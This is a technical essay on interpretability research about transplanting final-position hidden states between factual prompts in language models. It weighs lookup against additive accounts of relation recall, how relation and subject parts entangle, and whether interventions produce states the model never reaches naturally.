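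Transfer between formats could come from a shared part, or later layers could have learned to respond the same way to two unrelated vectors, one for each format. To tell these apart, an experimenter could subtract from each vector its format's average over all seven relations, which would remove $p_f$. If the remainder of the multiple-choice antonym vector then produced "sweet" without the bracket, the formats would share a relation part.

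## Does the model look up the attribute or favour typical answers?

A transplant that changes the model's answer from "German" to "Berlin" shows that the donor's state can switch the relation, but not how. On the lookup account, the relation code makes later layers retrieve Germany's capital in particular and ignore its language, currency and rivers. On the additive account, the relation code raises the scores of all capitals, "Germany" raises the scores of everything associated with Germany, and Berlin comes first because it gets both increases, without the model ever singling out Germany's capital.

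### Two routes to Berlin

The table shows a worked example of a transplant from "The capital of France is" into "The official language of Germany is". The logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) are invented.

| Next token | Lookup: total | Additive: from the capital code | Additive: from Germany | Additive: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Paris | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
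| German | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| French | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these were the only four tokens, Berlin would have a probability of 99.7 percent under the lookup account and 93.5 percent under the additive one. A study that records only the top answer would count both results as relation transfer. The two accounts differ in the lower-ranked answers, because addition also raises the scores of Paris and German.

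The accounts also differ in whether the relation and the subject interact. Let $L(s, r)$ be Berlin's logit in an ordinary run with subject $s$ and relation $r$, and compare four prompts:

$$I = L(\text{Germany}, \text{capital}) - L(\text{Germany}, \text{language}) - L(\text{France}, \text{capital}) + L(\text{France}, \text{language})$$

With the invented numbers, addition gives 7 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 0, and lookup gives 7 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 7. Whenever the relation and the subject each make a fixed contribution, $I$ is zero.

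Fixed contributions can't produce every set of facts. Suppose one writer was born in London and died in Paris, while another was born in Paris and died in London. Let $b$ be how much more "was born in" favours London over Paris, $d$ the same quantity for "died in", and $x$ and $y$ the same for the two writers. The four right answers require

$$b + x > 0, \quad d + x < 0, \quad b + y < 0, \quad d + y > 0$$

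The first two conditions imply that $b > d$, and the last two imply that $d > b$, so a purely additive model cannot satisfy all four.

Capitals and languages don't overlap in this way, because the name of a capital is hardly ever the name of a language. Most transplant experiments pair relations like these. Addition would also work well on the pairs that Agarwal took from grammar, since "walked" is both a past tense and a form of "walk". High rates of relation transfer on such pairs could occur whether the model looks up the attribute or favours typical answers.

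### Where the heads look after a transplant

Success on some of the 15 tasks in Variengien and Winsor's request-patching experiments is hard to explain with the additive account, because all the possible answers are of the same kind. In the translation tasks, the prompt contains an English article that mentions several people, then part of its translation, which stops just before a name. The model has to find the matching English sentence and copy the name from it. Raising the scores of all surnames would not help it choose, and no surname is typical of any one sentence, because the researchers filled them in from a list. Other tasks ask how many pencils are a certain colour, or which variable in a program has a certain type. Request-patching must have worked on most of these too, since it fell short in only 8 of the 106 combinations of model and task.

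They studied Pythia-2.8b more closely, using a transplant that replaces a request for a story's season with one for its main character's name. Before the transplant, a group of attention heads attended to the season in the story and raised its score. Afterwards, these heads largely stopped, while others attended to the character's name and raised its score instead. Compared with ordinary prompts asking for the name, the heads' attention was on average 7 percent weaker and their direct effect on the scores 11 percent smaller. The transplanted state redirected the heads almost as well as a real question would, as the lookup account predicts.

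But redirecting the heads is not enough. Variengien and Winsor also left the final-position state alone and forced every head to spread its attention over the story as it would if the question asked for the name. The name's average probability reached only 0.14, compared with 0.69 after a transplant. The late MLPs contributed 26 percent less than they do when the question asks for a name, whereas after a transplant their contribution was within 5 percent of normal.

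Variengien and Winsor speculate that the late MLPs detect a conflict between the question and the name, and lower the name's score. In the simpler additive account, the final-position state still contains the request for a season, so the MLPs boost seasons instead of giving names their usual boost. If this account is right, the model combines a lookup with a general preference for the right kind of answer, even when the answer is in the prompt.

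Their measure of direct effect cannot settle whether the model looks up the attribute or favours typical answers. They write that the measure excludes any component that raises the scores of all names whenever the question asks for a name. But their formula compares the right name with the story's other attributes, such as its season and city, rather than with other names, so it appears to count such a component in full. The measure therefore either misses the contributions that the additive account predicts, if the description is right, or mixes them with the contributions of heads that fetch the right name, if the formula is right.

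The lookup also varies more between prompts than the transplants suggest. For each prompt, Variengien and Winsor listed the heads and MLPs responsible for more than 3 percent of the total direct effect. Two prompts shared only 18 percent of these components on average, whereas repeated measurements on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83 percent. Among prompts that asked for the city, the overlap was still only 23 percent, partly because some heads respond to particular answers. One head contributed strongly only when the question asked for the city and the answer was Cusco, and another only when the answer was Valencia.

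So the model does not use the same few heads every time it has to find a city. A transplant still seems to engage the right heads. After a transplant, the main components overlapped by 57 percent with those in the matching ordinary prompt, compared with 33 percent for two ordinary prompts that both asked for a name.

The evidence is weaker for facts that the model has to remember. Variengien and Winsor argue in an appendix that their transplants on countries and famous people agree with the three-step account of Geva and colleagues, but this agreement concerns only the order of the steps. Their study of individual heads covers only questions about stories. The three questions about each famous person concern gender, continent and nationality, and their answers are so different that an additive model could pass the test.

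The text also appears to swap the criteria for two layer boundaries, which matters to anyone reusing them. It defines $L_1$, the last layer at which a transplant changes nothing, by a high probability of the donor's answer. It defines $L_3$, the first layer at which the donor's answer takes over, by a high probability of the receiver's answer. The paper's figure shows the opposite, which matches the boundaries' names.

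### Contributions that add up

The best evidence for the additive account comes from ordinary prompts. The final state is the sum of what all the heads and MLPs have added to it, so researchers can convert each contribution into vocabulary scores separately. Chughtai and colleagues also split the output of each head by source. A head's output at the final position is

$$h = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

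where $\alpha_k$ is the attention it pays to position $k$ and $v_k$ is the vector it brings from there. This separates what a head adds because of "Germany" from what it adds because of "capital".

They applied the method to 106 prompts with ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They called a head a subject head if the subject tokens contributed through that head more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation tokens did, averaged over the prompts for a relation. In a relation head the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads lie in between. Subject heads supplied 18 percent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent. These shares leave out several components that lower the score.

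The contributions of relation heads and MLPs hardly depended on the subject. When the prompt asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the tokens that the MLPs raised most included Niger, Georgia and Zimbabwe, and France was not among the top 50. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five main relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model did no worse on average, as would be expected if the relation's contribution were fixed.

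The answers ranked just below the correct one are often partly right. For the Eiffel Tower, the model ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third, and for the Colosseum it ranked Italy, Albania and Rome. Belgium and Albania are countries, as the question requires, but the wrong ones, and Paris and Rome are the cities where the landmarks stand. The pattern is weaker for capitals. When asked for the capital of England, the model ranked London first, but the next capital that the researchers checked came 36th, and the highest of England's other attributes came 220th. Neither was a serious competitor, though both ranks are high in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

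Lookup requires the relation to affect what the model reads from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a related attribute, all of them concerned with countries. But their method is poorly suited to finding others, because it measures only what each component adds directly to the scores and misses any effect on what later components retrieve. The results may also depend on model size. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, relation heads did favour the right answer, because information about the subject had already reached the relation words.

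Transplants are also a problem for the additive account, because relation heads above the transplanted layer can still attend to the receiver's "official language of". Whatever favours capitals must therefore come from the donor's state. Lower layers may have already added contributions towards capitals to that state, or it may contain information that makes later MLPs favour them.

Both are plausible, given the results in *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines the hidden state at the final position of prompts such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of". Liu and colleagues listed 200 typical answers for each relation, then counted how many of the state's top 50 tokens were on the list. In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the share rose from the first layer to about the 36th and then levelled off. Blocking the MLPs at that position lowered it much more than blocking attention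 did. A transplant in the middle layers would therefore carry over some typical answers, and later MLPs would add more.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model extracts the right answer from this collection of typical ones. They note that the right answer ranks higher as the share rises, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the layers of GPT2-XL. This is weak support, since any two quantities that both grow through the network will be correlated. The right answer could equally have come from the subject.

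### Taking a linear approximation apart

The linear approximations of Hernandez and colleagues, known as linear relational embeddings, make it possible to separate the contributions of the relation and the subject. For a fixed relation $r$, let $f$ be the function by which the model turns the subject's state $s$ in a middle layer into the final state from which it predicts the answer. The approximation replaces this function with

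$$f(s) \approx b_r + \beta W_r s$$

To obtain $W_r$, the researchers choose a few reference subjects $s_i$ and calculate a matrix $J_i$ (the Jacobian) for each, which describes how a small change in the subject's state would change the final state. Averaging these matrices gives $W_r$, and averaging $f(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i$ gives $b_r$. The number $\beta$ is usually greater than 1, because otherwise the part that all subjects share dominates and the approximation gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

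Here $b_r$ is the relation part and $\beta W_r s$ is the subject part. If $W_r$ were the same for every relation, the approximation would be purely additive. For a lookup, $W_r$ must vary with the relation, so that it extracts the capital from Germany's hidden state for one relation and the language for another.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested how interchangeable the relation and subject parts are in OLMo-3-7B. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and 24 athletes. They combined the relation part for capitals with the subject part for largest cities and vice versa, and did the same with athletes' sports and playing positions. They also took subject parts from a prompt about a country's official currency and from the neutral prompt "is known for". The table gives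 the number of correct answers.

| Relation part | Its own subject part | Paired relation's subject part | Currency subject part | Neutral subject part | No subject part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | not tested | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | not tested | 21 | 6 |

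The relation part for capitals produces no correct answers by itself, so the 12 correct answers require information about the country. It must be the right country, because the score is also zero with the neutral subject part of a different one. For sports, the relation part alone gives the correct answer for 6 of the 24 athletes, because there are few sports and a typical one is often correct.

After the exchange, 12 capitals remain correct with the subject part for largest cities, but only 6 with the subject part for currencies. This suggests that $W_r$ varies with the relation and that some selection takes place, perhaps by kind of attribute rather than by exact relation. The 12 correct capitals may therefore not support the additive account, because capitals and largest cities are both cities, and the subject part for largest cities may already select cities from among the country's attributes.

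The counts are small, and Rohweder and colleagues chose $\beta = 3$ partly on the same countries and athletes. But the result held when they tried other reference subjects. Over 500 random choices for the relation part, the approximation named 10.7 capitals on average with its own subject part and 9.7 with the one for largest cities. The best test would have been to exchange the parts for fathers and mothers, since both relations have people's names as answers. They could not run it because the approximation matches the model's own answer for only about 7 percent of people.

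A larger difficulty is that the model answers correctly for all 22 countries on both relations, while the approximation does so for only 12 on each. Some of the approximation's errors seem to come from adding associations. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gives Paris, a capital with strong links to both countries. The model avoids these errors, so it must do something that the approximation leaves out, which could well be a more selective lookup.

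The main result of the same paper suggests when simple addition is enough. Rohweder and colleagues measured how prominent the model's answer is in the subject's representation when the prompt is just "is known for", with no relation specified. Across 28 relations, this prominence correlated at 0.74 with how often the linear approximation matches the model. For example, a country readily evokes its capital, so a general push towards capitals helps a lot. The approximation fails for people's fathers, whom most names do not evoke.

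Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) give more evidence that the selection is coarse in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They fitted an approximation for each of 47 relations and applied each one to the subjects of all the others. Several did well on relations they were not fitted for, in some cases getting more than 70 percent of answers right. For example, the approximations for the typical gender of an occupation and of a university degree overlapped, as did those for the country of a capital city and the country of a food.

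Christ and colleagues conclude that the approximations extract general properties such as "country of" or "gender of". Consistent with this, they compressed all 47 matrices, about 788 million numbers in GPT-J, into a shared structure of fewer than a million. This structure still gave more accurate answers than the usual method, which estimates each matrix from a few examples. The relation code in a transplant might be just as general. A code for "the city that belongs to this country" would turn "German" into "Berlin" as reliably as a code for "capital of".

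### When typical answers cannot help

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how a model could select answers by relation. In their one-layer model, all relations share the same set of possible answers, and each relation assigns them to subjects at random. No answer is typical of any relation, so favouring typical answers doesn't help, and crossed facts like those of the two writers are common.

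Their solution stores all of a subject's attributes in its embedding, the vector with which the model represents the subject. Each relation has its own block of the vector, and a small MLP passes on only the block that the prompt asks for. The simplest gate of this kind works as follows. Let $x$ be an entry in the block, either 0 or 1, and let $g$ be 1 if the prompt asks for that block's relation and 0 otherwise. The gate outputs

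$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + g - 1)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $g = 1$, the output is $x$. If $g = 0$, it is always 0. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the embedding and the MLP need to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. The MLP is therefore much too small to store the facts themselves.

Trained models learned similar solutions. In models trained on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, the researchers could change one attribute in a subject's representation. The model then gave the new answer for that relation, while its answers for the others mostly stayed the same. They also froze a trained model, invented a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts. It had learned to apply a relation to whatever attributes the subject's vector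 contained. On the lookup account, the layers above a transplant have the same ability.

When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings of such a model too small for 16 relations, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37 percent expected by chance. A model that fails to select the right attribute should therefore sometimes answer "German" when the prompt asks for Germany's capital, while a model that relies too heavily on typical answers should name the wrong capital.

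It is unknown whether large pretrained models use such a selector. Ravfogel and colleagues show that linear probes can recover attributes from the subject's state in several of them. On a standard collection of facts, the probes found the first token of the right answer 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. But the additive account also requires the subject's state to contain the subject's attributes, so the result doesn't favour either account.

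Facts that change over time, such as who holds an office in a given year, provide a test in pretrained models because the same subject and relation have several answers of the same kind. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that four open-weight models use two routes for such facts. In one, the date changes the subject's state to fit the year, and the relation changes how much each attention head reads from that state. In the other, the final position reads the date directly, and its MLPs turn this into a preference for the answer from the right time. Their contributions add together, and most prompts use both routes.

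The first route reads selectively, as the lookup account describes, but its output is one term in a sum, so the two accounts are compatible. After a transplant into the prompt about Germany, the relation code could redirect some heads to read the country's capital and also make later MLPs favour capitals in general. Transplants between relations that share the same set of possible answers, such as place of birth and place of death, would show how well the redirected heads find the right attribute when a preference for typical answers cannot help.

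## What failed transplants show about entanglement

A transplant from "The capital of France is" into "The official language of Germany is" fails if the model answers anything other than "Berlin". Most failures have simpler explanations than entanglement, but the donor's state may sometimes entangle the relation with the subject, so that "capital of" can't be transplanted without "France". A state can also contain both a relation and a subject without entangling them.

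### Two senses of entanglement

The difference becomes precise once each part of the final-position state $x(s,r) = c + u_r + w_s + z_{s,r}$ has an exact definition. Take a set of subjects and a set of relations, and record the state for every combination. The parts are then averages, plus whatever the averages leave over:

$$c = \mathbb{E}_{s,r}[x(s,r)], \qquad u_r = \mathbb{E}_{s}[x(s,r)] - c, \qquad w_s = \mathbb{E}_{r}[x(s,r)] - c$$

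$$z_{s,r} = x(s,r) - c - u_r - w_s$$

Here $c$ is the mean, $u_r$ the relation part, $w_s$ the subject part and $z_{s,r}$ the interaction part. This is a two-way analysis of variance. The split is exact for any set of states, because $z_{s,r}$ is whatever remains after subtracting the other three parts. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits transformer states in a similar way, by a token's position and its context.

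In the weaker sense of entanglement, co-presence, the state contains a relation part and a subject part that interact little. The part that encodes the request for a capital is then the same for France and Germany, so an experimenter could in principle replace it alone. In the stronger sense, interaction, $z$ is large enough to matter, so the state represents "capital of" differently for different countries. Switching the case of a letter is an extreme example because the operation depends on the letter.

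Suppose that a state has just three entries, with these invented values:

| Prompt | Relation entry | Subject entry | Mixed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital of Germany | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Language of France | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Language of Germany | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Changing a request for a language into one for a capital requires adding 2 to the relation entry, whatever the country. The mixed entry must rise by 2 for France but fall by 2 for Germany, so no single vector corrects it for both. The mixed entry averages to zero over the countries and over the relations, so it belongs entirely to $z$.

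The four-prompt comparison that reveals an interaction in the logits also works on the states, because their mean, relation and subject parts cancel. In the example, the comparison gives 0 for the relation and subject entries and −4 for the mixed entry. An experimenter can calculate it at every layer without changing the model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of explained variation that comes from the interaction between task and token. When this share is small, simple addition describes the states well. Neither measure shows whether later layers use the interaction.

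### Why answer copying fits both senses

A full transplant gives the receiver the state

$$c + u_{\text{capital}} + w_{\text{France}} + z_{\text{France},\text{capital}}$$

Even if $z$ is zero, this state encodes France as well as the capital relation. Any later layer that reads the subject from the final position will therefore push the output towards "Paris", just as it would if $z$ were large. The transplant moves all the parts at once, so the output can't show how the donor's state combined them.

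Wang and colleagues warn that a relation representation taken from the late layers would be entangled with subject information. Their evidence is that restoring a late final-position state to its clean value helps whether the noise was on the subject or on the relation. This shows that the state contains both kinds of information, but not that they are entangled, because a state that held them in separate parts would give the same result. Wang and colleagues also observed answer copying above layer 17, but that doesn't establish whether the two are entangled either.

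Some interaction between the relation and the country is likely near the top of the network, where the state has to favour Paris for one combination and Berlin for another. It could be absent only if the model adds a general preference for capitals to a general preference for things associated with the country. But interaction in a state that already represents the answer is weak evidence of how the model represented the request for a capital several layers earlier.

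### Tests that separate the two

Adding a difference vector such as $u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{language}}$ changes only the relation part, so it should work unless later layers depend on the interaction specific to Germany and capitals. Agarwal's averaged differences usually worked in the middle layers, which suggests that many subjects share much of the relation code there.

A stricter test would compare the average difference vector over many other countries with the exact difference vector for Germany at the same layer. The exact vector includes the interaction and fully reproduces the state of "The capital of Germany is", so any gap between their success rates would estimate how much the interaction matters.

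Another option is to patch only the directions in which the relation parts vary. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the new state is

$$\tilde{x} = x(s_2, r_2) + P\,[x(s_1, r_1) - x(s_2, r_2)]$$

If a full transplant at some late layer gives "Paris" but this partial one gives "Berlin", then the donor's state contained both parts separately, and the full transplant failed only because it moved both. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Agarwal tried the partial transplant on their factual prompts.

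A failure of the partial patch would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the interaction matters, or that the relation and subject parts share some directions, in which case the patch would also transfer part of the representation of France. Averaging does not prevent this overlap. If one entry of the state were the sum of a relation value and a subject value, the interaction $z$ would be zero, but no projection could separate the two values.

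The most direct test is to remove $z$ and see which predictions fail. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, did this for arithmetic with months. In a typical prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to supply the month that is the same length of time after May 13 (July). They varied the three months independently and split the final-position state into averages, as above, but with separate interaction parts for each pair of months and for all three together. Llama-3.1-8B had the right month among its top three predictions 85 percent of the time.

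Around layers 15 to 17 of 32, removing the interaction between the first two months, which mostly encoded the gap between them, sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, the three-way interaction became the important one, and it mostly encoded the answer. At those layers, keeping only the mean and the three-way interaction gave higher accuracy than leaving the state unchanged. Arora and colleagues repeated their experiments on six other models.

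Their results also show that measuring an interaction is not enough to tell whether it affects accuracy. The interaction between the second and third months had a clear structure, but removing it barely changed accuracy. Although interaction prevents an experimenter from moving one component alone, the combination can still work in another prompt that requires it. When they replaced the part that encoded the gap between months with the matching part from prompts about hours, most of the lost accuracy came back.

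This evidence comes from sums, where the model has to combine the months, so it doesn't show that the middle-layer relation code in factual prompts depends on the subject. The same method would suit facts too. Twenty countries and five relations need only 100 prompts, and the experimenter could remove $z$ at each layer and check whether the model still names the right capital. Arora and colleagues also ran a version with only the mean left in the state, to measure how much later layers recover by reading other positions. A factual version would need this control, because later layers could still read the words "capital of" in the prompt.

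### Kinds of failure

Failed transplants fall into four groups, most of which need no interaction to explain them.

| Failure | Explanation without interaction | What interaction would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Retained answer in early layers | The state has no usable relation code yet | Nothing different |
| Answer copying in late layers | The state contains the donor's subject or answer | The same output |
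| An answer that matches none of those expected | The transplant disrupts the output, or the model barely knows the fact | Success depends on which donor subject the experimenter picks |
| Low transfer for one relation | The facts are weak, or the code resembles another relation's | Success depends on how alike the two subjects are |

Failed transplants at early layers are the least informative, partly because the layer where the relation's effect appears varies between models. In the noise-and-restore test, it was about layer 4 in Mistral-7b-instruct and about layer 9 in a Llama chat model of about the same size. A transplant at layer 7 could therefore fail in the Llama model but not in Mistral, just because the relation appears later in Llama.

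The code may also be present but too weak to override the receiving prompt's own relation words. Wang and colleagues took the layer 7 state at the final position of a prompt about the capital of France and converted it into vocabulary scores. "City" was already the second-ranked token, although few transplants at about that depth succeeded.

Late failures can be a matter of timing as well, as with the overlapping layers in mT5.

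The unexpected answers could be more informative about interaction, but the studies report little about them. For the ten relations Wang and colleagues tested, between about 5 percent (currencies) and 15 percent (athletes' sports) of middle-layer transplants gave neither the target answer nor the donor's. These shares include retained answers.

Knowing what the unexpected answers were would help explain the failed transplants. A wrong capital, such as "Madrid", would mean that the relation had moved but the model had failed to apply it to Germany, as might happen if the relation's representation were partly specific to France. An answer of "euro" would point to a damaged or ambiguous request. An article or a line break would mean very little.

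If the interaction mattered, some donor subjects should also work better than others, because each brings its own $z$. Wang and colleagues varied the donor's subject when they inserted relation states into prompts without a relation, and accuracy changed fairly little. This suggests that interaction plays a small role in the middle layers. They also plotted states from many subjects with t-SNE, which arranges vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, and the states formed a separate cluster for each relation. The plot is weaker evidence, because t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters, and tight clusters would only show that $u$ is large compared with $w$ and $z$.

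### Why some relations transfer less well

Low transfer for a relation often seems to reflect how reliably the model recalls the facts. In the relation-rewriting experiment, the five lowest success rates were for superheroes' true names and enemies, company heads, the colours of foods and company headquarters. Of the eleven relations, these were the only five for which Mistral-7b-instruct could complete no more than half of the facts in an ordinary prompt. Wang and colleagues removed the facts that the model got wrong, but it probably recalled the remaining facts in these relations less reliably than well-known ones such as the capital of France.

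Popovič and Färber studied a different problem, telling relations apart. In a harder version of their test, the probe had to choose among 16 relations instead of five. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, ranged for Llama-3.1-8B from 40 percent for "part of" to 99 percent for the constellation of a star. Family relations scored low, at 47 percent for mothers, 48 for children and 41 for spouses.

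The probes were less precise for relations with many possible answers and for those whose subjects and answers are also linked in other ways. They also did worse when the signal was spread over many attention heads. They did better when the example sentences shared vocabulary, although further analysis suggested that most errors did not come from relying on particular words. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model's state may encode several relations between the same two people in overlapping directions. They stress that their evidence is correlational.

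The count of links calls for caution. In Wikidata, the source of these counts, pairs joined by "mother" or "child" have almost exactly two links on average, presumably because the database records the relation in both directions. The measure may therefore mostly identify relations that have an inverse. The 16 options also included mother, child and spouse, which are easy to confuse.

This kind of overlap is between relations, here $u_{\text{mother}}$ and $u_{\text{child}}$, and doesn't require any interaction with the subject. A transplant of "mother of" might then produce the wrong relative of the right person. An experimenter who counted only the expected answers couldn't distinguish this failure from one caused by interference from the subject.

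A relation that is easy to identify may still be hard to transplant. The constellation of a star was the easiest relation for probes to identify in all four models that Popovič and Färber tested. But when Wang and colleagues inserted relations into prompts that named only the subject, it was one of the two for which they singled out a drop in accuracy. Mistral-7b-instruct completed only 157 of the 362 constellation facts in the original data. Its state may clearly encode that the answer should be a constellation, even though the model has trouble producing the right one.

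### How word order matters

The causal mask allows the relation words in "Germany's official language is" to absorb information about Germany. In "The official language of Germany is", the state at "Germany" can instead absorb the request for a language. In both cases, the final position may receive a mixture of subject and relation information from a single word.

Chughtai and colleagues found a clear case of the first kind in Pythia-6.9b. In prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one late attention head at the final position attended only to the relation words, but it promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked all attention from the relation words to the subject, the head promoted much the same sports for every player. It remained the most important relation head, so the block had removed the information about the player,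 while the head still promoted sports in general.

A similar test on heads that attend to both the subject and the relation gave mixed results. Chughtai and colleagues measured where the right answer ranked in what each head took from the relation words, then blocked most of those words from attending to the subject. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the rank worsened in eleven, improved in three and did not change in four. For one head, Italy fell from first to 78th in the Colosseum prompt. The average fall was 167 places, but only about 9 without one extreme case.

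A donor like "France's capital is" could therefore pick up traces of France along with the request for a capital. These traces seem too weak to matter much in the middle layers, since Wang and colleagues, as well as Wang and Xu, successfully moved relations using prompts that put the subject first.

There is less evidence about whether subjects absorb relations. Popovič and Färber trained some of their probes only on what attention heads brought to the final position from the last token of the subject. These probes identified the relation correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 90 to 91 percent for probes on the heads' full output and 20 percent for guessing among the five relations. The model had already read the whole sentence with its names blanked out, so the subject's state could have included the relation. But the type of subject could also have indicated the relation,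 since only a star, for example, has a constellation.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined how many layers a model needs to prepare the subject's state. They froze that state at one layer, used the frozen version in all higher layers and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. On average, the state was ready by about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. If the relation strongly affected this preparation, the order of subject and relation in the prompt should matter. They found no strong trend, although the state was ready somewhat later in Llama when the subject came first. Only a few of their prompts had that order.

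They also found that in about 15 percent of the layer sequences they identified as sufficient for an answer, later tokens needed correct information from the subject's position as early as the first layer. This bears on co-presence because some trace of the subject may reach the final position long before it controls the answer.

Geva and colleagues also used attention knockout to compare prompts that put the subject first with prompts that put the relation first. Subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both. Blocking attention to the relation words had a larger effect, over more layers, when those words came first. However, in GPT-type models, blocking attention to the first token of a prompt lowers the probability of the answer whatever that token is, so this difference is weak evidence about the relation itself.

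### Relation-first prompts

Wang and colleagues found that the stages in their noise-and-restore test were less distinct with templates such as "Tell me that the capital of France is". (The figure's caption describes the stages as obvious, which contradicts the text.) They suggest that the models' attention may depend on a word's position in the prompt.

Most of Agarwal's transplants succeeded even though all the templates put the relation first, so transplants don't seem to need subject-first prompts. The two studies used different models and tests. Wang and colleagues report no transplants with the relation-first templates, so their finding of blurred stages applies only to restoring noisy states.

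The noise may cause some of the blurring. When "capital" comes before "France", noise on "capital" also damages the state at "France", which attends to it. Restoring the final-position state then recovers the relation, but later layers still have to look up the answer from a damaged subject, so the relation's effect should look weaker than it is. When the subject comes first, noise on the relation words cannot reach "France". A transplant between two ordinary prompts adds no noise, whichever order the words come in.

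Agarwal's result also limits how much the subject's state can depend on the relation. In the receiver "The official language of Germany is", the model computes the state at "Germany" after reading "official language of". If that state contained only what the model needs to name a language, the model would lack the information to answer a transplanted request for a capital.

### Past tenses and other word forms

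Past tenses, comparatives and similar word forms are the clear exception to these stages, because the subject affected the final position before the relation did. Wang and colleagues suggest that grammatical rules need less processing than facts do.

Agarwal reports the usual order, with the relation first, for a mixture that includes such tasks. The published results do not name the relation pairs, but judging by the number of test cases, 66 of the 132 probably concern words rather than countries.

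If so, the pooled rates set a minimum for the word tasks. Even if every transplant between countries succeeded, 38 to 48 of the 66 word cases (58 to 73 percent) must also have succeeded, depending on the model. For the 42 cases that involve tenses and participles, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 33 to 57 percent, so these could have succeeded noticeably less often than the rest.

Agarwal's patches between prompts with the same relation provide a further check, because their average success rate weights eight families of prompts equally, and five of those families concern word forms or opposites. If the subject controlled the final position early in even two families, the average should have passed 20 percent in the early layers. It did not stay above 20 percent until layer 16 in Llama-3.2-3B, and until a later layer in each of the other three models. So at most one family could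 have had strong subject control from the start.

The early effect Wang and colleagues found may be a case of co-presence. "Walked" is so similar to "walk" that a slight trace of the verb at the final position could raise the probability of the right answer without yet determining it.

When the donor and receiver prompts were about the same subject, relation transfer in Llama-3.2-3B, pooled across relation pairs, passed 40 percent at layer 6 but did not stay above 50 percent until layer 14. The gap may mean that some pairs transferred at much lower layers than others. Separate curves for each pair would show whether the pairs that transferred only at higher layers were the word forms, as the results of Wang and colleagues suggest.

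## What a successful transplant does and does not prove

When a transplant changes a model's answer from "German" to "Berlin", it shows what the model did in one altered run. The usual conclusion is the broader claim that language models normally carry a separate relation code at the final position. Inferring that claim from the result requires five premises.

1. The model gave the donor relation's attribute for the receiver's subject. In the middle layers, this happened in roughly four out of five transplants or more.
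2. The donor's state contained neither its own subject nor its own answer in a form that affected the output. Answer copying was uncommon in those layers, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy varied little with the donor's subject.
3. The later layers processed the state as they normally would. The best evidence is Variengien and Winsor's comparison with ordinary prompts, in which the attention heads behaved much as they did after a transplant, but it covers questions about stories rather than remembered facts.
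4. The model relies on such a state in ordinary use.
5. The tested prompts and models are representative.

Most of the doubt concerns the last three.

### States the model never produces

An intervention can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, and the model's later layers may then behave in ways they otherwise never do. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this can easily happen in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. They prove that the same can happen with nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

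Grant and colleagues also measured how much altered states differ from natural ones in trained models. They tested three common methods: adding an average difference, rebuilding a state from a small set of learned features, and swapping a learned part of a state. In each case, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods, because the difference is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute.

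A small constructed network shows how an intervention can produce the expected output through a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active, and natural inputs from class A only ever activate the first two. Adding the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B makes the network output A, but for one of the two kinds of B input, this happens only because the third unit switches on. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state led to A in some contexts and to an unrelated class in others.

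This is a worry for Agarwal's relation directions, which are average differences added to a state. A full transplant is safer in one respect, because the model really produced the donor's state. But the combination is still unnatural, because the final position now encodes a request for a capital while the earlier positions still encode "official language of". If we treat the states at all positions as a single long vector, the transplant replaces some of its coordinates and keeps the rest, as in the disc example.

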